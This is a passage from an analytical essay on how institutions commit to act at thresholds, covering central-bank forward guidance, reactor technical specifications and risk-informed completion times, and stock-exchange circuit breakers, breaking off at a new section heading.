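The forecast depended on productivity, or output per hour worked. If output grows by 3 percent and productivity by 2 percent, employers need about 1 percent more hours. If productivity doesn't grow, they need about 3 percent more, and will probably hire more people. British productivity had fallen back to about its 2005 level, and the Bank's date assumed it would recover. Ward called that assumption questionable, and added that investors gave the forecast little weight, partly because of the committee's poor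 forecasting record.

A fairly small error in the productivity forecast was enough to close the gap between unemployment and the threshold. About 32 million people in Britain were working or looking for work, so the gap of 0.8 percentage points came to roughly 260,000 people. If productivity grew by one point less than forecast in a single year, employers could make up the difference by hiring about 1% more workers, or 300,000 people. That would bring unemployment to the threshold if the labour force stayed the same size. City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* put the number of new jobs needed at about 750,000, presumably because the labour force would grow during the wait.

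In November 2013 the committee brought forward the date by which it expected unemployment to reach 7 percent to the third quarter of 2015, with a two-in-five chance of reaching it by the end of 2014, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England plays down faster fall in unemployment says Capital Economics*. Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, stressed that 7 percent was only a "way station" where the committee would reassess. But the committee's minutes, published by the Bank of England (2013), record that most forecasters in a Reuters survey expected the first rise in interest rates within two quarters of the threshold being reached. The forecasters seem to have treated the threshold almost as a trigger.

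By February 2014 the Bank had raised its growth forecast for the year from 2.8 to 3.4 percent, and Carney conceded that the economy had been "stronger than we thought", as COVER's *BoE says rates on hold 'for some time'* reported. Output had been higher and productivity lower than the Bank forecast, and both made unemployment fall faster.

Reaching the threshold early doesn't by itself count against the Bank's choice of threshold. The Bank had chosen unemployment partly because it did not know what productivity would do. If productivity recovered with demand, unemployment would fall slowly and low rates would last longer. Otherwise unemployment would fall quickly and the committee would reconsider sooner, which it did without first having to correct its forecast.

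The Bank then reached a different conclusion from the one its August reasoning suggested. In August it had reasoned that if productivity was weak and unemployment fell quickly, the economy would have less room to grow without inflation. In February it judged that spare capacity was still 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP. About half of this was the gap between unemployment of 7.1 percent and its equilibrium rate, according to Pearson's *The MPC* (2014). Inflation had returned to 2 percent, which made waiting easier to defend, and none of the three knockouts had ended the promise.

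Under the new guidance, the committee would try to absorb all the spare capacity within two to three years. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2014) confirm that the guidance would apply once unemployment reached 7 percent. The Bank therefore kept its threshold until unemployment reached it, while the Federal Reserve dropped its own just before that point. The Bank now linked rates to some 18 indicators, according to Markit's *Bank of England sets out expected course for interest rates* (2014), which called reliance on one indicator a possible "hostage to fortune".

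Johnstone (2014), in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance*, reported that analysts found the result confusing. Six months earlier, the committee had itself rejected a measure of spare capacity because nobody can observe it and the public would struggle to understand it, and both objections still applied. The economist George Buckley, in *Carney's forward guidance replaced by traditional policymaking*, thought the Bank had given up a conditional commitment and gone back to judging each piece of news as it came, which seems right.

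### Why the Federal Reserve stopped acting on forecasts

When the Federal Reserve raised rates in December 2015, officials estimated that maximum employment meant an unemployment rate of 4.9 percent, barely below the actual rate. They forecast that a tight labour market would lift inflation to 2 percent. Unemployment fell to 3.7 percent by July 2019, but inflation stayed below the goal. *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (Eggertsson and Kohn, 2023) describes a growing consensus among policymakers that the rate rises had been a mistake.

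In August 2020, the Federal Reserve revised its statement of strategy. It would now respond when employment fell short of its maximum level, but no longer when employment exceeded it. After long periods of low inflation, it would also aim for inflation moderately above 2 percent for some time. Hetzel (2021), in *The Recovery from the Great Recession*, pointed out before inflation rose sharply that the Federal Reserve was giving up pre-emptive rate rises.

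The committee turned the strategy into a promise on 16 September 2020. It also dropped its earlier commitment to assess "realized and expected" economic conditions.

| | Bank of England, August 2013 | Federal Reserve, September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment condition | Unemployment of 7 percent | Maximum employment, as the committee judges it, with no number |
| Inflation condition | Forecast inflation of 2.5 percent or more cancels the promise | Actual inflation must reach 2 percent and be on track to exceed it moderately for some time |
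| How the two combine | Either one frees the committee | The committee waits for both |
| Other exits | Inflation expectations; financial stability | The committee may adjust policy if risks to its goals emerge |

The way the conditions combined mattered at least as much as the move from forecasts to realised outcomes. Under the Bank's promise, high inflation could only shorten the wait before raising rates. Under the Federal Reserve's promise, however high inflation rose, it could not end the wait while employment fell short, unless the committee used its general exit. The words "on track" kept one forecast in the Federal Reserve's promise, but that forecast could only lengthen the wait.

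Two officials voted against the statement. Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed wanted to wait to raise rates until core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, had reached 2 percent on a sustained basis. Observers saw this as the softer position on inflation, but it had no employment condition, so it might have let the committee raise rates sooner in 2021. Robert Kaplan of the Dallas Fed wanted more freedom to set rates once the economy was on track to meet the committee's goals.

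Eggertsson and Kohn show that counting only shortfalls also biases policy towards inflation. A small example, with mostly invented numbers, uses the kind of loss formula that Evans proposed in 2011. Suppose the committee can steer unemployment only to within one point, and is equally likely to miss in either direction. Each point by which unemployment falls adds 0.34 points to inflation, an estimate that Eggertsson and Kohn cite. If the committee minds misses in both directions, it does best by aiming at the natural rate. If it minds only high unemployment, and aims *d* points below the natural rate, then

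expected loss = ½(1 − d)² + 0.34² × (1 + d²)

The loss is smallest when *d* is about 0.8, and inflation then averages about 0.3 points above target. Officials had accepted some upward bias to offset the years in which rates near zero had left inflation too low. But if each one-point fall in unemployment in a tight labour market added a full point to inflation, the same aim would push inflation 0.8 points above target. The Federal Reserve had taken the inflation forecast out of its promise, but it still needed a model of what waiting would do, and in that model waiting raised inflation very little.

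In December 2020, the committee also made itself slower to respond. It promised to keep buying at least $120 billion of bonds a month until it had made "substantial further progress" towards its goals. Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, said it would give plenty of notice before slowing the purchases and would end them before raising rates. Eggertsson and Kohn see no sound economic reason for that order, since the committee could have raised rates while it wound the purchases down.

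### Waiting for maximum employment

Inflation on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure passed 2 percent in March 2021, reached 5 percent by October and peaked at 6.8 percent in June 2022, according to Romer and Romer (2024). The committee first raised rates in March 2022. The table, with figures from Eggertsson and Kohn, shows why the committee took so long to decide that the economy had reached maximum employment.

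| | Benchmark | March 2021 | Figures available in December 2021 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core inflation | 2 percent (the goal for overall inflation) | 1.6 percent (February) | 4.8 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Unemployment | About 4 percent in the longer run | 6.1 percent | 4.2 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Share of prime-age adults in work | 80.5 percent before the pandemic | 76.9 percent | 79.1 percent | 80 percent |
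| Vacancies per unemployed person | 0.63 on average, 1993 to 2008 | 0.88 | 1.6 | About 2 |

Three of these measures describe the labour market, and they conflicted. Unemployment and the share of adults in work pointed to an incomplete recovery. Vacancies per unemployed person passed 1 in May 2021, which had previously happened mostly in wartime. Eggertsson and Kohn suggest that many workers' skills no longer matched the available jobs, because people were buying more goods and fewer services. In May 2021, Kaplan and researchers at the Dallas Fed warned that the labour market was tighter than the usual measures showed, but the warning seems to have had little effect on the committee's account.

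On 15 December 2021, the committee removed the inflation condition because inflation had exceeded 2 percent for some time, and repeated that it would keep the rate near zero until the economy reached maximum employment. It could have used its general exit but never did. That exit had no numerical threshold, so the committee did not have to discuss it when inflation reached any particular level.

### The guidance or the forecasts

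Orphanides (2023) blames the guidance, arguing that the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank fell into a "forward guidance trap" and delayed rate rises while they went on buying assets. *Policy Rules and Forward Guidance* (2022) accepts that hardly anyone predicted the inflation of 2021, but it also attributes the late start to the guidance and not to forecast errors. Eggertsson and Kohn think the strategy and the guidance delayed the response and probably made inflation somewhat worse. But they consider the delay fairly short given what officials knew, and they don't claim that a quicker response would have prevented the surge.

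In March 2022, Powell said that the inflation had been "sudden" and "unexpected", and that the framework was not to blame. A good deal of evidence supports him. Inflation rose around the world as new virus variants and then Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted supply. Rogoff, in *The Fed Does Not Deserve All the Inflation Blame*, assigns the Federal Reserve some of the blame, but also gives large roles to political pressure and uncertainty about inflation. Private forecasters made much the same errors as officials. In late 2021, both groups still expected inflation to fall from about 5 percent to about 2.5 percent during 2022.

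These forecasts suggest that the Bank of England's knockouts would probably not have ended the Federal Reserve's promise much earlier. Projected inflation would probably have stayed within a 2.5 percent limit until March 2022, when officials sharply raised their projections and began raising interest rates. Longer-term inflation expectations also barely moved.

Removing the requirement for maximum employment would have made more difference. Unemployment in March 2021 was already below the Federal Reserve's 2012 threshold, so the older promise would have stopped binding a year before the rate rise. The 2020 guidance clearly removed the option of acting earlier, but it is doubtful that the committee would have used it, because it expected inflation to fall by itself.

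In November 2022, Powell said of the promise to wait for both conditions, "I don't think I would do that again." He continued to defend the wider strategy and, according to AIER's *Rethinking the Fed's Framework* (2025), maintained that it played no part in the inflation surge. AIER, a think tank, disagrees and argues that the strategy helps to explain why prices remain high. Both positions are compatible with Eggertsson and Kohn's view that the guidance went further than the strategy required.

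The Federal Reserve reviewed its strategy again in 2025. *Pandemic and War Inflation* (Lipińska, Martínez García and Schwartzman, 2025), one of the background papers, examined how other countries had fared. The statement the Fed published that August dropped the plan to make up for low inflation by aiming above 2 percent. It also dropped the word "shortfalls" and restored the "balanced approach" to conflicts between employment and inflation, while still allowing that employment can sometimes run above its estimated maximum without causing inflation. The statement covers goals and strategy, so it doesn't by itself stop a future committee from making another promise with two conditions.

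### Forecast conditions and outcome conditions

If a central bank's promise depends on a forecast, the bank can act before the harm arrives, but only if the forecast is roughly right. Waiting for realised outcomes removes the need for a correct forecast, but the bank then starts late, and its actions take more time to work. In 2020, the Federal Reserve used realised inflation only as a minimum that had to be reached before it could act. It could also have set a higher level at which the promise would lapse. If that level had been 5 percent, the committee would have been free to act by about October 2021, five months before it did.

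A lower limit would have taken effect sooner but caused more false alarms. Judging by core inflation, a 3 percent limit would have released the Federal Reserve from its commitment in the first half of 2021. In Britain, inflation was 2.9 percent in August 2013, just below that limit, partly because of price rises that the Bank of England had good reason to ignore.

In *Has the Fed Escaped the Forward Guidance Trap?*, Orphanides (2023) criticises the Federal Reserve for holding its rate at zero while actual and expected inflation were both rising. He proposes a rule that adjusts the rate as the inflation outlook changes. Such a rule has an advantage over a threshold even when the forecasts are too low. If forecast inflation rises from 1.8 to 2.3 percent when the right figure is 4, the rule still calls for a somewhat higher rate, while a threshold of 2.5 percent has no effect until the forecast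 reaches it.

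## Calculating the limit and the time allowed: reactor technical specifications

Unlike the two central banks, which set no deadline for acting once the economy reached their thresholds, an American reactor licence sets a deadline for almost every limit, often in hours. Engineers derive many of these limits, called technical specifications, by analysing what would happen in an accident. The specifications forced a Connecticut reactor to shut down in 2012 when the seawater that cooled it became warmer than they allowed. They failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a prohibited leak ate through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid before anyone noticed in 2002.

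### What the licence contains

A reactor heats water by splitting atoms in metal-clad fuel rods. Three barriers keep the radioactive material inside: the cladding, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, a rule dating from 1968, requires anyone applying to operate a reactor to propose limits that protect these barriers. The applicant derives the limits from a safety analysis of how the plant would behave in a set of assumed accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attaches the approved limits to the licence, so the operator can't change them on its own.

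A limit can come directly from the safety analysis. In an example from an NRC training manual, the *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, the analysis assumes a maximum cooling-water pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch (psi), so the limit is also 1,325 psi.

The table shows the whole chain, with examples from different reactor designs.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
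| Safety limit | Protects a barrier; past it, the operator must shut down and needs the NRC's permission to restart | Cooling-water pressure of 1,325 psi |
| Automatic trip setting | Makes equipment act before the reactor reaches a safety limit | The reactor shuts itself down at 109 percent of indicated full power |
| Limiting condition for operation | Sets the least equipment or performance needed to keep running | Four emergency water tanks available |
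| Surveillance requirement | Sets what staff must check, and how often | Each tank's valve is open, every 12 hours |
| Required action | Tells the operator what to do when a condition isn't met | Repair the tank |
| Completion time | Limits how long that may take | 24 hours, then 6 more to shut down |

The automatic setting is the strictest kind of trigger, because no person decides anything when the reactor reaches it. When a limiting condition is not met, the operator has a limited time to make the repair. The operator can choose how to make it but has to shut down the reactor if time runs out.

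*Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum 2013), a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a reactor's emergency water tanks, called accumulators. If a pipe breaks, gas pressure pushes water from the tanks into the reactor, which gives pumps time to start. Three tanks are enough to cool the fuel, but the licence requires four because the analysis assumes that the water from one will escape through the broken pipe.

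In a 1980 letter to operators, the NRC explained that limiting conditions mostly require every redundant piece of safety equipment to be working, so that the plant could still cope if any one piece failed. The licence can allow time for repair because a plant that loses one piece has usually lost only its spare, and harm would require an accident, usually with a second failure, before the repair is finished. When two or more tanks are out, the operator gets only seven hours to shut down.

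How long a reactor can run with a fault depends on the interval between checks as well as the time allowed for repair. If a tank's valve closed just after an inspection, nobody might notice for 12 hours. The operator would then have 24 hours to fix it and six to shut down, so the reactor could run for 42 hours with a tank unavailable. The water must also contain enough boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps to stop the nuclear reaction. Staff check the boron every 31 days, or sooner if they add water, and have 72 hours to correct it. By the same calculation, the reactor could run for just over 34 days with too little boron. Lochbaum treats the longer repair time as a sign that boron matters less than an open valve, which seems right, though the interval between checks accounts for far more of the difference between 42 hours and 34 days.

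Since 1995, the NRC has used four criteria to decide what needs a limiting condition:

- instruments that warn the control room of serious deterioration in the vessel or pipes holding the cooling water
- a quantity or restriction that the accident analysis takes as its starting point
- equipment that the analysis relies on to control an accident
- equipment that experience or a risk assessment has shown to be important

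Davis-Besse had trouble with the first kind of condition and Millstone, the Connecticut plant, with the second.

### From the accident back to the trip setting

An automatic trip has to begin before the reactor reaches the safety limit, because the shutdown takes time and the instruments are slightly inaccurate. Engineers first find the analytical limit, the highest value at which the automatic system can start and still keep the reactor within the safety limit in the assumed accidents. They subtract the instrument's possible error to get the limiting trip setting, and usually choose a slightly lower setting. The reactor manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox sets out these steps in its *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2011), which also includes an allowable value for testing. If technicians find that an instrument would have acted beyond that value, they have to treat it as out of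 order.

Suppose the safety limit is 1,325 psi. The other numbers in this example are invented. In the fastest accident the engineers consider, pressure rises by 50 psi a second and keeps rising for 1.5 seconds after the trip signal. The analytical limit is then 1,325 − 75 = 1,250 psi. The pressure gauge may be wrong by up to 10 psi, so the limiting trip setting is 1,240 psi. The engineers subtract another 5 psi for safety and set the trip at 1,235 psi.

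The calculation is the same as the earlier one for the flood gate, except that instruments read the pressure almost continuously, so the interval between measurements is close to zero. As with the river, engineers don't need to predict when an accident will happen, but they do need to know how fast the pressure would rise.

The calculated instrument error depends on how engineers combine its sources. If calibration could be wrong by 6 psi and the gauge could drift by 8 psi before the next calibration, adding the two gives 14 psi. Both errors are unlikely to be at their worst in the same direction at the same time, so engineers can instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 10 psi. That raises the permitted trip setting by 4 psi without any change to the plant.

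Luoma, Engel and colleagues (1992) applied this kind of statistical combination to Unit 1 at Three Mile Island. They found that the operator could relax the trip setting for the ratio of reactor power to cooling-water flow from 1.08 to 1.1. This would leave more room for normal operation and reduce needless shutdowns.

Some allowances have also proved too small. In the 1970s, plants sent the NRC many reports of trip settings that hadn't allowed properly for drift. The industry responded by writing a standard for calculating trip settings, according to ISA (2000), the engineering society that publishes it. The NRC later acknowledged in a draft guide that setting errors could let plants operate outside their licence limits. In its current guidance, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation*, the agency asks operators to show that the settings protect the limits and that maintenance keeps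 the instruments working as the calculation assumes. In the invented example, calibrating twice as often might halve the drift to 4 psi, which would reduce the combined error from 10 to about 7 psi.

### How long a plant may run without its spare

The original completion times were based much less on calculation. According to the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving changes to these times, the agency set them using experience, insights about risk and engineering judgement. The usual values, 8, 12, 24 or 72 hours and 7 or 14 days, are suspiciously round. They are easy to schedule and audit, but nobody could have shown that 72 hours was right and 60 or 90 wrong.

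Completion times are hard to judge because shutting down has its own risks. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the plant needs working equipment to remove it. A short completion time limits how long the reactor runs with broken equipment, but if that equipment is part of the cooling system, a forced shutdown could be more dangerous than a few more days of running. In the flood-gate example, closing the gate early was at worst a nuisance.

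In the mid-1980s, the NRC began accepting arguments based on probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or the loss of outside power, and estimate how often each happens. For each one, they then estimate the chance that every relevant defence fails, and add up the results. The total is the core damage frequency, the yearly chance that the fuel overheats badly enough to be damaged. Analysts can recalculate it assuming any given piece of equipment is broken.

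In the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.177, the agency uses the difference between the two totals to judge a proposed completion time:

added chance of core damage = (yearly frequency with the equipment out − normal yearly frequency) × time out, in years

It does the same for a large early release, an escape of radioactive material before people nearby could be moved. An operator that wants a permanently longer completion time should show that using it once adds less than a 1-in-a-million chance of core damage. The guide allows 1 in 100,000 for a one-time extension if the operator takes effective steps to reduce the risk. The NRC revised the guide in 2021, and its notice, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), lists no change to these figures.

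A newer programme lets the operator recalculate the deadline during the repair. The licence keeps its original completion time, which the NRC calls the front stop. When that runs out, the operator may continue until the added chance of core damage reaches 1 in 100,000 or until 30 days have passed since the equipment failed (the back stop), whichever comes first.

| Rule | Core damage | Large early release |
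|---|---|---|
| Permanent longer completion time, for each use | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million |
| One-time extension, with steps to reduce risk | Below 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 1 million |
| Recalculated deadline, for each use | 1 in 100,000, and at most 30 days | 1 in 1 million |
| Point at which the programme requires steps to reduce risk | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Conditions an operator may not enter voluntarily | Rate above 1 in 1,000 a year | Rate above 1 in 10,000 a year |
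| Total effect of the programme on a plant | Below 1 in 100,000 a year | Below 1 in 1 million a year |

As an invented example, suppose a pump fails and its absence raises the core damage frequency by 1 in 10,000 a year. The added risk reaches 1 in a million after a hundredth of a year, or 3.65 days, by which time the operator must have started to reduce the risk, for instance by postponing other maintenance. It would reach 1 in 100,000 after 36.5 days, but the 30-day cap comes first and sets the deadline.

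Suppose that a generator also fails on the tenth day, and that the two failures together raise the frequency by 5 in 10,000 a year. The first ten days have used 2.7 millionths of the budget of 10 millionths. The remaining 7.3 millionths last 5.3 days at the new rate, so the deadline moves from day 30 to about day 15. The operator has to recalculate within 12 hours of the second failure, or sooner if the original completion time is shorter. A fixed completion time for the pump would not have changed, although other limits might have applied to the combination.

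The programme also bars the operator from using the calculation when a system has lost its safety function altogether, for example when both pumps of a pair are broken. If one pump fails and staff haven't found out why by the end of the original completion time, they have to account for the possibility that the same fault affects its twin. They can do this in the calculation or by taking extra precautions to protect the remaining equipment.

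The completion time depends on estimates of how often accidents start and equipment fails. The NRC argues that errors in these estimates matter less than one might expect. Extending a completion time exposes the plant to the same kinds of accident for longer, so an error tends to affect the risk both with and without the equipment.

That works only for some errors. If the analysts leave out an accident that doesn't involve the pump, both totals are too low by the same amount and the difference between them is still correct. But if accidents that need the pump start three times as often as the analysts estimated, the true difference is three times the calculated one. The pump's absence then adds 3 in 10,000 a year, and the budget of 1 in 100,000 lasts 12 days instead of 36.5. An operator relying on the original estimate could run for 30 days and use two and a half times the budget.

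Partly for this reason, the NRC doesn't automatically approve requests that meet the figures. It describes the figures as approximate and won't accept a request based on a risk assessment alone. Applicants must also show that they keep enough safety margin and several independent layers of protection. These layers guard against failures that nobody has foreseen, which neither a risk assessment nor a traditional accident analysis can include.

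### Ways round a limit

An operator that can't meet a limit can ask the NRC to amend the licence. It must describe the change in full, and the NRC judges it by broadly the same standards as a new licence. The process can be slow and expensive, so an industry task force drafts standard changes. Once the NRC approves a draft, operators can refer to it in their applications.

Operators have also moved some requirements out of the technical specifications and into separate manuals, which they can revise without an amendment. The NRC has encouraged much of this, because a minor limit can take up as much staff time as an important one. But each move shifts power over a commitment from the regulator to the company that made the commitment.

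A one-time extension lengthens the completion time for a particular repair and then expires. For shorter problems, the NRC can use enforcement discretion, which means it leaves the limit in the licence but tells the operator that it won't enforce it for a brief period. It does this mainly when compliance would force a shutdown with no benefit to safety. NRC rules also let operators depart from technical specifications in an emergency, if they must act at once to protect the public and no permitted action would be adequate.

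Since January 2021, the NRC has also let operators use risk information to show that a compliance issue has minimal safety impact. After a streamlined review, they can defer fixing the issue or avoid the requirement (Zoulis, *Expansion and Use of Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations*).

The Bank of England's own committees judged whether a knockout had cancelled its promise. Under a reactor licence, the operator has to make the case for an exception, and the NRC usually decides whether it is justified. This makes it somewhat harder for the operator to escape the commitment, provided that the regulator is willing to refuse.

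### Millstone 2 and the temperature of the sea

Unit 2 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut takes cooling water from Long Island Sound. Its safety analysis assumed that the water would be no warmer than 75°F (about 24°C), and its licence set the same limit. In an accident, the plant's emergency systems would depend on this water to carry away heat, and warmer water carries away less.

On 12 August 2012, the operator, Dominion, shut Unit 2 down because the water had become too warm. The reactor stayed shut for nearly two weeks, until the Sound had cooled. Unit 3, which draws deeper water, kept running. There was no equipment to repair at Unit 2, so a completion time could do little except allow time for the weather to change.

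Dominion then asked for a higher limit, and in 2014 the NRC raised it to 80°F after the company showed that the safety equipment could still remove enough heat with warmer water. The increase came from a revised analysis of how much margin the old limit contained, while the sea temperature at which the equipment would fail stayed the same.

The operator could follow the 75°F limit without a forecast, but the plant's designers had to estimate how warm the water would get, because a plant works poorly if the sea exceeds its limit every summer. The limit they chose suited the Sound when it was cooler. Millstone resembles the Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold in one respect. Each commitment held when the measured quantity reached an unexpected value, but its maker then wanted a different number. Millstone's new number, however, had to pass a test that someone else applied.

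The case for raising the limit depends on the calculation of heat removal and on how much margin remains if the Sound keeps warming. The shutdown and the reactor's later operation under the higher limit don't by themselves show whether the change weakened a safety rule to accommodate warmer water or made sensible use of spare capacity.

### Davis-Besse and the leak that nobody measured

The limit at Davis-Besse was much stricter. Its technical specifications banned any leakage through the pressure boundary, the steel wall that holds the cooling water, and required a prompt shutdown if operators found some. Such leaks were hard to find because operators calculated leakage mainly by tracking how much water the system lost, and a small loss could come from a harmless source such as a valve seal. A separate limit therefore allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources.

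The plant's unidentified leakage stayed below that figure. In early March 2002, workers were repairing cracked nozzles, the tubes through which the control-rod mechanisms enter the reactor vessel, when they found a cavity about the size of a football in the vessel's lid. Water had leaked through a crack, and the boric acid in it had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water at that spot.

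A threshold of zero had in practice become a threshold of one gallon a minute. A leak a tenth as large would release 144 gallons a day, enough to do serious damage over several years if the acid collected in one place. The stand-in variable was reasonable for detecting a burst pipe but far too coarse for detecting slow corrosion. Boric acid had also built up on the lid, and filters in the containment building had clogged with rust particles unusually often. Neither clue was tied to a numerical limit that required action, and the operator, FirstEnergy, explained them away or put off dealing with them.

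After other plants reported cracked nozzles, the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. Staff had estimated the risk of the extra weeks by considering whether a cracked nozzle might break off, but not whether acid might be corroding the lid. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision.

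The commitment therefore failed in two ways. The leakage measurements did not show that the limit had been crossed, and the regulator, despite good reason for suspicion, asked for firmer evidence before ordering a shutdown. A lower limit on unidentified leakage might have helped a little, but someone would still have had to look at the lid. In 2003 the NRC ordered operators to inspect their reactor lids regularly. Davis-Besse did not restart until March 2004.

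### Whether the limits mostly got looser

The NRC wrote in Regulatory Guide 1.177 that the requested changes it had reviewed since the mid-1980s, when based on risk assessment, had typically allowed longer completion times or less frequent tests. The Millstone change and the proposal for Three Mile Island were also toward looser limits.

This partly reflects who asks for changes. Tight limits cost an operator money in lost electricity and overtime, so it has a reason to look for limits that are tighter than necessary. Nobody at the plant has the same reason to look for ones that are too loose. The rules also make it easier to relax a requirement than to add one. To lengthen a completion time, the operator has to show that the added risk is small. To impose a new requirement on an existing plant, the NRC usually has to show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost, unless the requirement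 is necessary for adequate protection of the public.

Operators have safety reasons as well as financial ones for wanting the limits relaxed. Frequent tests wear out equipment, expose workers to radiation and occasionally cause the sudden shutdowns they are meant to prevent. A short deadline can lead staff to rush repairs. If engineers chose 72 hours because it was a convenient number, a careful calculation supporting seven days may well be an improvement. The NRC broadly shares this view and regards unnecessary caution as a distraction from the equipment that matters most.

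An Associated Press investigation in 2011 concluded that the NRC had repeatedly weakened standards, or failed to enforce them, so that old reactors could keep running. There is good evidence of a trend towards looser limits, but it is much less certain that this made reactors more dangerous, because better maintenance can keep a plant further from both the limit and the point of harm, even as the limit moves closer to that point. The newer programme also limits the total added risk, because small increases add up. If ten conditions each used a risk budget of 1 in a million once a year, together they would add 1 in 100,000 a year.

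Some changes went against the trend. The standard for trip settings made operators allow for drift they had been ignoring, and the inspections after Davis-Besse added a duty. The programme of recalculated deadlines also became stricter. In an early version described in the NRC training manual, an operator could sometimes extend a deadline after an unexpected failure had disabled every unit of a system, if the risk assessment still counted some of them as working. In November 2016 the NRC suspended its approval of the standard change because of concerns that arose during its reviews of individual plants. Under the later version, operators can't use the calculation after a complete loss of function.

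However, the programme has also given operators more control over the model that converts the risk budget into days, though the budget is still 1 in 100,000. Originally, a plant needed the NRC's approval before using a risk method that wasn't already accepted. Under the terms in the NRC's *Draft Model Safety Evaluation*, a plant may use a newly developed method once expert reviewers have found it acceptable and the operator has sent the NRC a report. The NRC doesn't have to approve the method first, but it must still approve changes to how a plant assesses whole categories of hazard, such as fires or earthquakes.

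### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. As of July 2026, the central rule on technical specifications, last amended in December 2024, still required operators to shut down the reactor or follow a permitted remedy when they failed to meet a limiting condition.

By then, a company could also get a license for a commercial nuclear plant under a separate set of rules, Part 53. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* keeps limiting conditions, regular tests and the duty to shut down or apply a remedy. It adds a limit on the amount of radioactive material in the reactor and its supporting systems if a release of that material in an assumed accident could exceed the safety criteria. It doesn't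 list automatic trip settings as a separate requirement, although its general category of operating limits could cover some of the same requirements.

Part 53 requires limiting conditions only for equipment that the plant formally classes as safety-related. For other equipment that matters to safety, the operator must set its own controls, including who can change the plant's configuration and which parts of the organisation must agree. This probably lets the operator adjust more of its commitments without asking the NRC to amend the licence. The effect will depend on how much equipment each new design leaves outside the safety-related class.

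## Acting automatically: stock-market circuit breakers

American stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which, like a reactor's automatic trip, need no decision from anyone once a threshold is reached. Under the current rule, the exchanges stop all trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls by a set percentage in a day. They adopted circuit breakers in 1988 and have changed the trigger levels three times since. They halted the market twice on one afternoon in October 1997 and four times in March 2020. The rule is simple to apply, but its levels have gone out of date more than once, and regulators still can't say whether a halt calms a falling market.

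### How a halt works

The rule has three levels, according to the *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The exchanges measure each fall from the index's close on the previous trading day.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close |
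|---|---|---|
| 7 percent (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13 percent (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20 percent (Level 3) | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day. If the index falls 7 percent, recovers and falls 7 percent again, trading continues unless the loss reaches 13 percent. The 3:25 p.m. cut-off lets the market close normally. A halt that began at 3:24 would end at 3:39, and the exchanges would then need several more minutes to reopen trading in every share.

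The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator FINRA and advisers from six financial firms, describes the mechanics. Each morning, a data system that serves all the exchanges calculates the three trigger values from the previous close. From 9:30 a.m., when regular trading opens, the system receives a new value of the index every second. If the index is down 7 percent, the system sends out a message, the exchanges halt every share they list, and the options exchanges stop as well. After 15 minutes, each exchange reopens each share it lists with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price.

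On 4 November 2026, for example, the S&P 500 closed at 7,688.62, which set the next day's trigger values at 7,150.42, 6,689.10 and 6,150.90. The index closed on 5 November at 7,353.73, down 4.36 percent, according to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day* (2026).

### Why the rule needs little forecasting

Anyone can see the S&P 500 at any moment, whereas the Federal Reserve had to estimate how far the economy was from maximum employment. The exchanges also need almost no margin for delay, unlike the town with the flood gate, because they read the index every second and stop most trading almost at once.

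Trading in S&P 500 futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index's value at a later date, took longer to stop. These futures trade on the CME, a Chicago exchange. The CME doesn't receive the automatic message, so in March 2020 its staff halted trading by hand after hearing about the halts on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun.

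A false alarm also does little harm, because the halt is short and ends by itself. The exchanges only have to think that the risk of disaster after a 7 percent fall justifies stopping trading for 15 minutes, not show that disaster would follow if trading continued. That argument is weaker for the 20 percent level, which closes the market until the next day.

Finally, nobody has to decide on the day whether to close the market. An official making that choice during a crash would face pressure from all sides, and the announcement itself might frighten investors.

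The rule does need a model of consequences. Its makers care about liquidity, the ability to buy or sell quickly and in large volume without moving the price much, because trading breaks down in an uncontrolled way if buyers disappear. They use the fall in the index as a proxy for that danger, but a fall of a given size may not mean that buyers have gone. The index is also less reliable at the start of the day, when many of its shares haven't traded yet. On 16 March 2020, the S&P 500 crossed the 7 percent level one second after the market opened, before most of its shares had completed an opening auction on their main exchange.

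### From points to percentages

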